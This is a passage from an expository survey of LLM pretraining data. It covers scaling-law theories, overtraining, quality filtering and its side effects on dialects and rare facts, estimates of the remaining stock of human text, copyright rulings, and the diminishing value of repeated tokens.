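The formula summarises measurements without explaining them. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) derive the exponent for data from two properties of text. The first is how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as a predictor uses more of the earlier tokens. The uncertainty approaches a minimum, and the excess above that minimum shrinks as n^−γ, where n is the number of earlier tokens used. The second is the correlation between tokens n places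 apart, which weakens as n^−λ.

A model can learn to use a distant token only if the training text contains enough examples to show that the correlation is real. In a corpus of D tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about 1/√D. A real one stands out when n^−λ is larger than this, so the greatest usable distance grows as D^(1/(2λ)). Substituting this distance for n in the rule for uncertainty gives

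loss above the minimum ∝ D^(−γ/(2λ))

TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, has γ = 0.325 and λ = 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. Doubling the usable distance then takes 3.4 times as much text and removes about 20% of the loss above the minimum. The exponent for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, is 0.141. When the researchers trained small models on growing portions of each collection, the loss fell at nearly the predicted rates.

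This is strong support because γ and λ were not chosen to fit those curves. However, γ had to be estimated from the predictions of trained models, since simple counting does not work for long stretches of text. The tests also reached usable distances of only a few tens of tokens, while today's models can take in more than 100,000. The derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to use all the text within the usable distance. The predicted exponents are well below the 0.28 and 0.37 fitted to Chinchilla's runs, which used different text, so the theory does not yet explain the formula that developers know best.

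Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) offer a rival account in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, in which a model learns separate skills and pieces of knowledge, starting with the most frequently used. If the kth most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+a), and a model must process the same number of examples to learn each skill, then with D tokens it can learn a number of skills proportional to D^(1/(1+a)). The loss from the skills it still lacks falls as D^(−a/(1+a)). Each further skill is rarer, so it takes more text to learn and helps with fewer predictions.

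In a test on an artificial task of 500 small puzzles, some much more common than others, networks learned each puzzle rather suddenly, but their average loss fell smoothly as a power law. The pattern was less clear in real language models. Some tokens became predictable suddenly as models grew, but the loss on most fell at several model sizes, perhaps because predicting them takes several skills.

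The theory's numerical predictions fit less well. In this theory, a is also the exponent for parameters, so the corrected Chinchilla value of 0.348 implies a data exponent of about 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) likewise reports that the theory usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training steps.

Both accounts trace the power law to patterns in the text. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) does the same for a toy model that predicts each token from the one before it, starting from the fact that a few tokens are very common and most are rare. But *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) reports experiments with toy models in which a power law appears even though the data contains none. The power law arises from softmax, the function that turns a model's scores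 into probabilities, when the model has to make confident predictions. The exponent is always about one third, which lies between the original and corrected values of β.

*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) extends this to the hypothesis that different data or model designs change only the multiplying constants, such as B, and not the exponents. If so, better data would lower the loss but would not make the remaining loss fall by a larger fraction with each doubling. However, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that exponents can depend on how researchers prepare the data. The exponents predicted for TinyStories and WikiText differ, but their margins of error are too wide to settle whether the hypothesis holds. Rigorous mathematics cannot settle this yet either, because no such analysis covers transformers, the type of network used in nearly all large language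 models, according to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026).

### Overtraining

Training on twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but developers also pay to run the finished model. A model with half the parameters costs about half as much to run. Developers therefore often train a smaller model on much more text, a practice called overtraining.

According to the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with 35 billion parameters needs about 3.6 trillion training tokens to match the loss of a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion. This takes 30% more training compute, but the smaller model takes less compute to run, which offsets the difference once users have run about 2.5 trillion tokens through it. A model with 17.5 billion parameters would need 29 trillion tokens and more than five times the training compute of the 70-billion-parameter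 model. A model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could not match that loss with any amount of text.

Overtraining is now normal, especially for small models. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) compiles the parameter and training token counts that developers published for 257 base models. The medians below are for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

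| Parameters | Median tokens per parameter |
|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | about 6,800 |
| 1 to 10 billion | 1,040 |
| 10 to 100 billion | 210 |

Very large models can be much closer to 20 tokens per parameter. Llama 3.1-405B was trained on 16 trillion tokens, or about 40 per parameter. Like other published figures, these figures may not represent the strongest models.

Overtraining can be more worthwhile when a developer has a model attempt the same problem many times, because repeated attempts multiply the compute needed to run it. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) argues that developers should then choose the model's size, the amount of training text and the number of attempts together, and that this favours small, heavily overtrained models.

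### Changed data, repeated data and post-training

The constants in a scaling law apply to one kind of text, one tokeniser and one way of training. Hoffmann's team repeated part of its study on a different web corpus and on code. The exponents for parameters were 0.50 for the web text and 0.53 for the code, so the nearly equal split between parameters and tokens held, but the loss predicted for web text still can't be used as a prediction for code. Better data can also change the best split. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding by the Chinese company DeepSeek that the best number of tokens per parameter is lower for higher-quality text.

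Chinchilla's formula also treats every token as new, because the training runs used to fit it covered less than one epoch of the corpus. Repeated text usually lowers loss less than new text does. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) explains this by the fact that another pass over the same corpus provides no examples of rare skills that the corpus lacks. Researchers have fitted separate scaling laws for repeated data.

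Finally, the formula predicts a base model's loss on text, not its performance on tasks, and it does not account for post-training.

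## How selecting data changes what a model gains from it

Scaling laws measure text in tokens, regardless of what it is about or how well it is written. Developers train on a small part of the text they could collect, and which part they choose makes a large difference. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), models trained on carefully selected pages needed about a fifth as much compute as models trained on lightly cleaned web text to reach the same test scores. Most of this selection is quality filtering, which means using rules or a trained classifier to keep only the documents likely to be useful for training.

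### Rules, classifiers and ratings

Hand-written rules usually come first because they take little compute. One rule requires a page to use very common English words, such as "the", "of" and "with", at least twice in total. This keeps almost all ordinary prose but removes pages such as lists of product codes. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) measured how much Common Crawl text remains after several common filters.

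| Filter | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|
| At least two very common English words | 50.4% |
| Limit on repeated lines and phrases | 45.3% |
| Classified as English | 28.2% |
| All the rules used for RefinedWeb | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb's rules, deduplication and a quality classifier) | 2.1% |

Rules can filter out broken pages but not confused explanations, so developers also collect examples of the kind of text they want and train a classifier to distinguish them from ordinary web pages. For DCLM-Baseline, the examples were answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply and a collection of instructions with model-written answers. Its classifier uses fastText, which converts words and short phrases into lists of numbers, averages them over the page and turns the average into a probability that the page resembles the examples. This is fast enough to run on billions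 of pages. The developer then keeps the pages with the highest probabilities.

A language model can also follow written instructions to rate pages directly, for example on how useful they would be for teaching. Rating every page this way would cost too much, so developers have the model rate a sample and train a small classifier to imitate it. They made the educational version of FineWeb this way. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 models trained on 172 billion tokens chosen with the help of such ratings did significantly better on eight tests than models trained on randomly chosen text. But in the DCLM contest, the simpler fastText classifier beat filters based on language-model ratings, although its developers had tried many sets of examples and kept those that led to good test scores.

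Tests therefore influence what counts as quality, even when nobody says so. A method called BETR, for benchmark-targeted ranking, explicitly uses tests to select data. It takes example questions from standard tests and a sample of 10 million web pages, and converts each question and page into numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. It then ranks the pages by their similarity to each question, and a page's score is its best rank for any question. A fastText classifier learns to recognise the top tenth of pages and scores the rest of the corpus. The questions come from the tests' training sets, and the researchers removed pages that overlapped with the evaluation questions.

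BETR needed about half as much compute as DCLM-Baseline to reach the same scores. Models did best on the tests that the selection targeted, but lost some of their broader abilities. When the selection targeted 39 other tests instead, the models still matched or beat models trained on data from the usual filters on the original tests, which is good evidence that they learned more than the style of one test. Mohri and colleagues cite a finding that classifier filtering may raise test scores without improving language modelling in general, as measured by the loss on "high-quality" text.

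### Choosing a mixture

Besides selecting web pages, developers decide how much code, mathematics, scientific writing and book text to include. When the number of training tokens is fixed, adding more of one leaves less room for the others. Developers can set the proportions by judgement. GPT-3's training, for instance, covered Wikipedia 3.4 times but Common Crawl less than once, as Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*.

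A more systematic method is to train many small models on different mixtures, fit a formula that predicts performance from the proportion of each group of documents, and train the large model on the mixture with the best predicted performance. Other methods adjust the proportions during training. Both approaches treat all documents in a group alike, so raising the share of code adds bad code as well as good unless another filter removes it. The best proportions also depend on the goal, since learning to program does little to raise a score on a test of everyday knowledge.

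Developers often change the data mixture near the end of pretraining, in a stage called midtraining. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it as further training on a smaller, better mixture while the learning rate falls, to improve skills such as mathematics and reasoning. Using the best text late makes sense because a small collection can make up much of this stage without many repeats. It also isn't followed by a long stretch of ordinary web text, which might weaken what the model has learned from it.

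For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used 100 billion tokens at this stage, less than 2% of the number used in the larger model's main run. Synthetic mathematics from one source made up 10.7% of these tokens, and a set of instructions with answers made up another 5%. The team first tested datasets separately to see which improved particular skills, then trained on combinations to check that the gains remained. Even the "best" text can be mostly web pages, as in the midtraining collection for the previous model, Olmo 2, where filtered web pages made up about 90% of the tokens outside the mathematics portion.

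For all but the smallest Olmo 2 model, the developers ran midtraining several times on the same data mixture, each time in a different random order, and averaged the resulting parameters. Averaging reduces the influence of any one order.

### What filtering does to the scaling law

A filter that helps a small model may not help a large one, so comparing losses at one model size can mislead. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, made 23 datasets from Common Crawl, 14 by filtering and nine using text rewritten by a model. They trained more than 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters and fitted Chinchilla's formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, to each dataset. They measured the loss on the same outside texts for every dataset, because a filter that removes difficult text makes the remaining text easier to predict.

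All five constants changed with the data. The table shows some of the results for filtered text. The last two rows both start from the text in the third row.

| Training text | A and α | B and β | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting text | 1,012 and 0.26 | 1,537 and 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Offensive pages removed | 6,415 and 0.44 | 643 and 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Placeholder text and stray code also removed | 3,212 and 0.39 | 442 and 0.17 | 0.50 |
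| Only pages with high PageRank kept | 1,959 and 0.30 | 210 and 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Exact duplicates removed | 2,472 and 0.34 | 157 and 0.16 | 0.05 |

The changes in B and β have opposite effects on the data term. After the filters and exact deduplication, the term is about half as large at 10 billion tokens, but each doubling of the text then reduces it by only about 10%, compared with 15% for the starting text. The advantage therefore shrinks as training gets longer. The datasets' rankings often changed with scale, and a dataset that was best for a fixed amount of compute was not always best for a fixed model size.

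Filtering also changed the best balance between parameters and tokens. With ten times the compute, the best number of tokens per parameter rose by a factor of only 1.1 for the starting text, but by 2.1 to 2.5 for the filtered datasets. This is the opposite of DeepSeek's finding that better text needs fewer tokens per parameter. Extrapolated to the compute used for Llama 3.1-405B, the best ratio differed between datasets by a factor of up to 182. This is a very long extrapolation, because the models trained on filtered text had at most 8 billion parameters and 40 billion training tokens, and Llama 3.1-405B used about 20,000 times as much compute as a run of that size.

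The fitted constants are unreliable. An unavoidable loss (E) of 0.05 is far too low for real text, and Chinchilla's fits gave 1.69 and 1.82. When Ardalani and colleagues checked a large set of fits, 59% gave an E below 0.1, apparently because the fitting program had shifted part of the unavoidable loss into the other terms. A more stable method that kept E near a theoretical estimate showed the same general trends. In an appendix that lists other exponents for the same datasets, β is again lower for the deduplicated text than for the starting text (0.21 versus 0.25), but α is 0.35 for both.

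The fall in β is therefore better supported than the rise in α. If the fall is real, it is evidence against the hypothesis that data changes only the multiplying constants in a scaling law. It also makes the simpler approach of *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) less promising. That paper adds a term for data quality to Chinchilla's formula, but a single quality score could not explain why the ranking of two datasets reverses as models grow.

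Selecting text by an intuitive measure of quality can fail to improve a model. PageRank, which Google's founders developed for web search, scores a page by the links it receives from other important pages. Models trained on text from high-ranking pages did better than those trained on text from low-ranking pages, but no better than those trained on the text before this filter was applied. Text from pages missing from the ranking table gave the best results, probably because those pages were newer.

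### How much progress came from data

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most of what researchers usually call algorithmic progress. A September 2026 experiment tested this for pretraining. The researchers chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The corpora ranged from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. The researchers trained models on combinations of these recipes and corpora, using between 10^17 and 10^19 operations, and gave the models ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

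The saving from a newer corpus is the compute needed to reach a given score with the older corpus divided by the compute needed with the newer one. At 10^19 operations, better data gave a 12.0-fold saving between 2019 and 2025, and better models gave a 3.7-fold saving.

The researchers measured a joint saving in compute of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the two separate savings would overstate this, because it would imply that a developer who switched from the 2019 recipe and corpus to those of 2025 would need 44 times less compute. The researchers still describe the gains as mostly independent, because adding a fixed effect for each recipe to a fixed effect for each corpus explained 88% of the variation in test scores.

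The runs were tiny. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10^19 operations are enough for a model with about 300 million parameters, and Llama 3.1-405B used almost four million times as much compute. The researchers give several reasons why the result may not hold for large models:

- Small models have little capacity, so they may benefit more from careful filtering than large ones do.
- Many changes to model design did not make small runs much cheaper, but they stopped large runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Without them, developers could not have used so much compute at all.
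- The tests favour some kinds of text. The Pile, a corpus with 22 sources including medical papers, legal opinions and code, did worse than OpenWebText, probably because the questions were mostly about ordinary English prose.

The numbers also depend on the recipe and corpus chosen to represent each year. The experiment is reasonable evidence that data work mattered more than model design for small models on easy questions. It did not measure gains from reinforcement learning, synthetic data or new sources. Most of the corpora were different selections from the same Common Crawl pages, and the gains from better selection within a fixed supply must eventually run out.

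### When rougher data is better

Strict filtering leaves less text to train on. The filtered dataset DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion tokens. Training on as many tokens as Llama 3.1 (16 trillion) would mean going through it about four times, and matching Qwen3 (36 trillion) would mean going through it more than nine times. A developer who wants new text rather than repetition has to accept pages that the filter scored lower.

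Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) argue for strict filtering in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*. They found that, with suitable changes to the training recipe, training for up to ten epochs on a strictly filtered dataset gave better results than one pass over a dataset ten times as large, at several levels of compute. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) likewise reports that in German, where less text is available, repeating a small, information-dense selection worked better than training on new text chosen at random.

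Mohri and colleagues found the opposite when they let models train for as long as it helped. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, applied five filters to it, and trained models of several sizes on each version, repeating the text as needed. A model with 15 million parameters did better on most of the filtered versions however long it trained, but models with 330 million parameters or more eventually reached their lowest loss on the unfiltered sample. DCLM-Baseline's filter left only about 14 million tokens of the sample, which might have made the comparison unfair, so the researchers repeated the test with 100 million tokens of that dataset. The unfiltered sample still gave better results.

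The researchers then deliberately added pages with all their words shuffled. These pages hurt the smallest model but eventually helped the 330-million-parameter model, even when there were several times as many of them as normal pages. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" and "Paris" close together, which carries some information. The researchers think large models can also learn to handle bad text separately, so it interferes less with what they learn from good text.

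Text that looks normal but is false could do more harm. For four subjects from the MMLU exam questions, the researchers had a language model check related pages, and those that supported the right answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by more than ten to one. In a simplified model, suppose that a fraction p of the relevant pages are right, and that a filter keeps a fraction r of the right pages and w of the wrong ones. The fraction that is right after filtering is

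p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × w)

Filtering raises the share of correct pages only if the filter keeps correct pages at a higher rate than wrong ones. If 90% of the pages are correct before filtering, a filter that keeps 2% of the correct pages and 3% of the wrong ones lowers that share to about 86%.

The compute needed for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text grows quickly with the size of the corpus. A billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text needed one pass over the 670-million-token sample to outperform RefinedWeb's filter, but about ten passes over a sample of 10 billion tokens. For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that unfiltered text would outperform filtered text at about 10^30 operations, which with four passes over the pool would mean a model with about 170 trillion parameters. That compute is roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest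 current pretraining runs, so their result is not a reason to stop filtering now.

A looser filter may become worthwhile much sooner. Jha and colleagues found that unfiltered pages used once gave better results than DCLM-Baseline text repeated 32 times, and they expect a filter between these extremes to do better still. They also found that repetition does more harm in models that use only some of their parameters for each token, as many of the largest now do, which strengthens the case for looser filters.

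The BETR researchers estimate that the best share of text to keep rises from 3% at 10^20 operations to 30% at 10^23. Their largest runs used 10^22, so the 30% figure is an extrapolation. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports no clear trend in similar tests and suggests that the extrapolation may explain the disagreement.

How often a model has to repeat the selected text may explain much of the conflict. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) found that a broader selection worked better when the pool was small, but a stricter one worked better when the pool was large enough that the model barely repeated anything. In the experiments above, strict filtering still worked better at ten passes but did worse at 32, though the two comparisons used different alternatives. Four to nine passes over DCLM-Baseline would be just below that range, so developers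 with the longest runs have good reason to test looser filters, while those with short runs can filter strictly.

### What filters discard by accident

Strict filters can erase rare facts. Suppose a fact appears on 30 pages and a filter picks pages without regard to it. If the filter keeps 13% of pages, the chance that it removes all 30 is 1.5%. If it keeps 2.1%, the chance is 53%. A fact on thousands of pages would survive either filter, so the facts lost are mainly about obscure subjects.

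Dialects are at risk for a different reason, because filters often treat unfamiliar grammar and vocabulary as signs of poor quality. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched public corpora for African American Language, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. The list of banned words used to filter the corpus C4 removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those classified as African American Language. The share of documents in this variety fell about thirtyfold, from about 0.03% in FineWeb to 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, the educational selection from FineWeb. Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automatic filters on web text, and 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English typical of white Americans.

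The classifier used to find these documents makes many mistakes. When speakers of African American Language checked a sample of the documents it found in C4, they saw features of the language in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms or artists' names, so the true shares are probably even lower. The word list removed many texts that the speakers considered offensive or stereotyped, as its designers intended, but they judged more than a quarter of the remaining texts inappropriate.

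Word lists cause similar problems for some subjects. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. A list of sexual terms flagged 77% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned non-transgender people. Two annotators reviewed a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. The researchers deliberately included many cases where the automatic systems disagreed, so 88.5% is not the filters' overall error rate.

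Language filters can also discard useful text. The English filter removes 72% of the tokens in Common Crawl, including most text in other languages. A developer who wants a model to work in a smaller language has to keep that text and may need to filter it less strictly than English text. Ordinary tests may not show what a filter has removed. Deas and colleagues point out that the tests developers use to choose data are unlikely to contain African American Language, so a filter can remove nearly all of it without lowering the scores.

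## How much human text is left and what repeating it buys

Pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year while web text grows by 3%, according to estimates cited by Kim, Kotha and colleagues in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*. A developer with more compute than text can train on the same pages repeatedly, pay for text that is not freely available, or add text written by models. How soon developers need to do this depends on how much usable text exists and how much of it they can get.

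### Estimating the stock

The best-known estimate of the usable stock of public human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens, from Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024).

They started from the size of Google's index, which they estimated at 250 billion pages. An average page in Common Crawl has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes:

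250 billion × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

All three numbers are uncertain, especially the number of pages, which could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The researchers therefore ran a simulation that drew each number from a range of plausible values. The median result was 510 trillion tokens.

| Source | Median estimate (tokens) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 trillion | 100 to 260 trillion |
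| Indexed web | 510 trillion | 130 to 2,100 trillion |
| Whole web | 3,100 trillion | 1,900 to 5,200 trillion |

To estimate how much text the whole web holds, Villalobos and colleagues added up estimates of what internet users upload each year (180 to 500 trillion tokens in 2024). This total includes text on closed platforms that search engines can't reach. The researchers doubt that developers will use much of it, because training on private posts and messages would violate users' privacy and because competing companies hold the data. Using all of it would delay the point at which developers run out of text by only about a year and a half.

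Estimating the usable stock from the 510 trillion tokens takes two adjustments, the first for quality. The researchers judged from published filtering experiments that developers could use 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance. FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens are about 12% of the estimate for Common Crawl, near the bottom of that range. FineWeb contains only English, so a corpus in all languages would keep more.

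The other adjustment is for repetition, since a model can learn from a page more than once. The researchers assumed that repetition multiplies the effective amount of text by three to five. With middle values of 20% for quality and four for repetition, 510 trillion tokens become about 100 trillion different tokens, equivalent to about 400 trillion with repetition. Their published summary puts the stock at 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Much of this stock is repetition, since at three to five uses each, 300 trillion tokens correspond to only 60 to 100 trillion different ones.

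### The forecast, seen from late 2026

To predict when a single training run would use the whole stock, Villalobos and colleagues projected the size of training datasets in two ways and gave each equal weight. One projection continued the historical growth of about 2.4-fold a year, starting from 10 trillion tokens in 2024. The other started from a forecast of training compute, C, and assumed 20 tokens per parameter. Since compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, this gives

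tokens = √(20 × C / 6)

The combined projection has training datasets reaching the size of the stock of human text in 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. A training run of that size would take about 5 × 10^28 operations. Overtraining by a factor of five, meaning five times as many tokens per parameter, uses √5, or about 2.2, times as much text for the same compute and moves the date to 2027. Overtraining by a factor of 100 would have exhausted the stock by 2025.

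The 2022 version of the forecast was too pessimistic. It put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and predicted that developers would use it up by 2024, although PBS gives the predicted date as 2026. The researchers had assumed that about half of a good corpus must come from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages could do better than curated sources, which raised their estimate of the high-quality stock fivefold. Evidence that models can train on the same text several times raised it by another factor of two to five.

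The newer forecast has held up better so far, although the data for checking it is poor. Starting from 10 trillion tokens, growth of 2.4 times a year would give 24 trillion in 2025 and 58 trillion in 2026. Qwen3 was ahead of this trend in April 2025 with 36 trillion tokens, but some were synthetic. The corpora that smaller developers described in 2026 are no larger than Qwen3's. Marin has about 23 trillion tokens, and JoyAI-LLM Flash was trained on about 21 trillion.

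Compute provides another check on the forecast. Mohri and colleagues' estimate for the largest current pretraining runs works out to about 5 × 10^26 operations, a hundredth of what the forecast associates with full use of the stock of human text. Such a run would process about 41 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, or about 91 trillion with fivefold overtraining (100 tokens per parameter). If compute kept growing fourfold a year, runs would reach 5 × 10^28 operations around the start of 2030. With fivefold overtraining, they would exhaust the stock at about 6 × 10^27 operations, in late 2028. The forecast's range still looks reasonable, but its earliest years now seem unlikely.

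### Narrower access

These estimates count existing text, whether or not a developer may use it. A website can list the crawlers it does not want in a file called robots.txt. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit training datasets, reported in 2024 that such exclusions had risen sharply within a year, especially on the actively maintained sites that supply much of the best text.

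Crawlers can ignore robots.txt, but they have a harder time getting past Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites. In July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites and started testing a system that lets site owners charge crawlers for each page.

Some owners sell access to their text instead. OpenAI has signed licensing deals with news publishers such as News Corp and Axel Springer, and Google has one with Reddit. The terms are mostly confidential, so outsiders can't calculate a reliable price per token.

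Blocking crawlers affects new text most, because developers and archives already have copies of older pages. It also affects developers unequally. A large company can pay for access to a news site, while an open project that depends on Common Crawl loses the site's new articles if the owner blocks that crawler.

### Copyright rulings and settlements

American law allows some copying of copyrighted works without permission under "fair use". Courts consider, among other things, whether the use turns the work into something new and whether it harms the market for the original.

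The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024 over the use of their books to train Claude. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that the training was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not, according to Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025). He also accepted Anthropic's practice of buying and scanning printed books.

Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and another judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The company will pay about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of them (Associated Press, *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books*, 2026). The settlement is the largest known in a US copyright case, and the judge rejected arguments that it was too small (Reuters, *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit*, 2026).

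If an average book has 100,000 tokens, Anthropic is paying about three cents a token, or $31 billion per trillion tokens. Buying one copy of each book at $20 would have cost about $10 million, plus scanning. The settlement pays for past piracy and does not set a price for licences, but it gives developers a strong reason to obtain books legally, which is cheap under Alsup's ruling.

Other courts may not follow that ruling. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, also decided in June 2025, another judge ruled for Meta largely because the authors offered too little evidence that its models harmed the market for their books. Both judges confined their decisions to the facts before them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026).

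The first decision by a US appeals court went against the developer. Ross Intelligence had trained a legal search engine on thousands of headnotes, short summaries of points of law, from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service, and on 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit rejected its fair-use defence. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) notes that the case did not involve generative AI. Ross was also building a direct competitor to Westlaw, which makes its position weaker than a general chatbot developer's.

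The court called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. Critics object to its decision that copyright protects the headnotes. Authors Alliance argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright protection to wording when there are only a few ways to express the idea.

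US courts had still not settled the general question by 5 November 2026 (Williams, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, 2026). The next major decision may come in a group of cases against OpenAI. CCIA, which represents technology companies and argues that training is fair use, describes these cases in *AI and Copyrights* (2026) as the most important opportunity yet to resolve the question.

A 2019 European Union directive allows developers to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the owner has opted out. A machine-readable opt-out may therefore have legal force there. In November 2025, a court in Munich found OpenAI liable over song lyrics that its models had memorised. The same month, the High Court in London held that Stability AI's image generator was not itself an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it. Both cases mainly concerned whether a model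 contains copies of its training data, so they leave much of the law on collecting that data unsettled.

### The value of a repeated token

A developer who can't get more text can train on the same text for several epochs. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps across 400 training runs, with models of up to 9 billion parameters and up to 900 billion training tokens. For a fixed amount of compute, training for up to four epochs gave almost the same loss as training only on new text.

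To describe the decline after that, they replaced the number of training tokens in Chinchilla's formula with a smaller, effective number:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of times they are repeated after the first pass, so four epochs mean R = 3. The constant R*, fitted at about 15.4, controls how fast repeated text loses value. The first repeat is worth nearly as much as new text. After 15.4 repeats, another repeat is worth about 37% as much as new text, and the value continues to fall towards zero.

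| Epochs | Effective text, as a multiple of the different tokens |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 15.2 |

By this formula, repetition can make a corpus at most as useful as one 16.4 times its size. Going from 16 epochs to 40 takes 2.5 times the compute but increases the effective text by less than half. This is why Villalobos and colleagues assumed in their forecast that repetition multiplies the effective text by no more than five.

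### When repetition does harm

Under the formula, an extra epoch can be useless but never harmful. In practice, a model that sees the same text too often starts to learn peculiarities of it that don't help predict other text. Its loss on the training text keeps falling while its loss on held-out text rises, which is called overfitting. Kim and colleagues point out that Muennighoff's team knew this and excluded most of the overfitted runs.

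Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count every repeated token as new in Chinchilla's formula and then add a penalty. Its simplest form is

extra loss = P × R × N / U

where N is the number of parameters and P is a fitted constant. The penalty doubles if the developer doubles the number of repeats or the size of the model, or halves the amount of different text. They fitted this to models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained for up to 16 epochs. It also fitted the earlier team's published results better than that team's own formula did. A more detailed version, in which each extra repeat does more harm than the one before, fitted better still.

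The formulas recommend different ways to spend the same compute. Lovelace and colleagues tested this by training the model that each one recommended. With 500 million different tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations, the results were:

| Formula | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, counting repeats as new text | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
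| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

Muennighoff's team had recommended putting extra compute into more epochs rather than a larger model. Lovelace and colleagues, who recommend the opposite, trace the disagreement to the constants in the underlying Chinchilla formula, which Muennighoff's team had taken from other researchers' runs. When Lovelace and colleagues fitted the constants to the Muennighoff team's own runs instead, the two analyses agreed.

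Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, avoided relying on a formula for the value of repetition. They trained models of each size on different amounts of new text and looked up how much new text gave the same loss as a repeated run. In a second epoch, a token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 new tokens. With more epochs, the average value of the repeated tokens fell, reaching half that of new text at roughly

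critical number of epochs = 2.7 × (training tokens per parameter)^0.24

This is about five epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and ten at 300. Each repeat counts for half as much as the first pass, so five epochs are worth about as much as one pass over three times as much unique text, and ten are worth about 5.5 times as much. Muennighoff's formula gives 4.5 and 7.8 times. The newer measurements are less favourable to repetition, but they support the forecast's factor of three to five.

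Chai and Xiong's experiments also help to explain why earlier studies disagreed about large models. When they kept the corpus fixed, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with 2 billion, but it hardly changed when the corpus grew in proportion to the model. A developer who doubles the size of a model without finding more text should therefore repeat the text fewer times.

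Repeating one part of the corpus several times before moving on to the next gave a much higher loss than spreading the same number of repeats across the whole run. Text that is easier to predict lost its value faster when repeated.

### Using compute to save text

The experiments so far mostly kept the usual training settings. Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They used 200 million tokens from the DCLM corpus and first tried the standard approach of more epochs and larger models. Beyond a certain point, both raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

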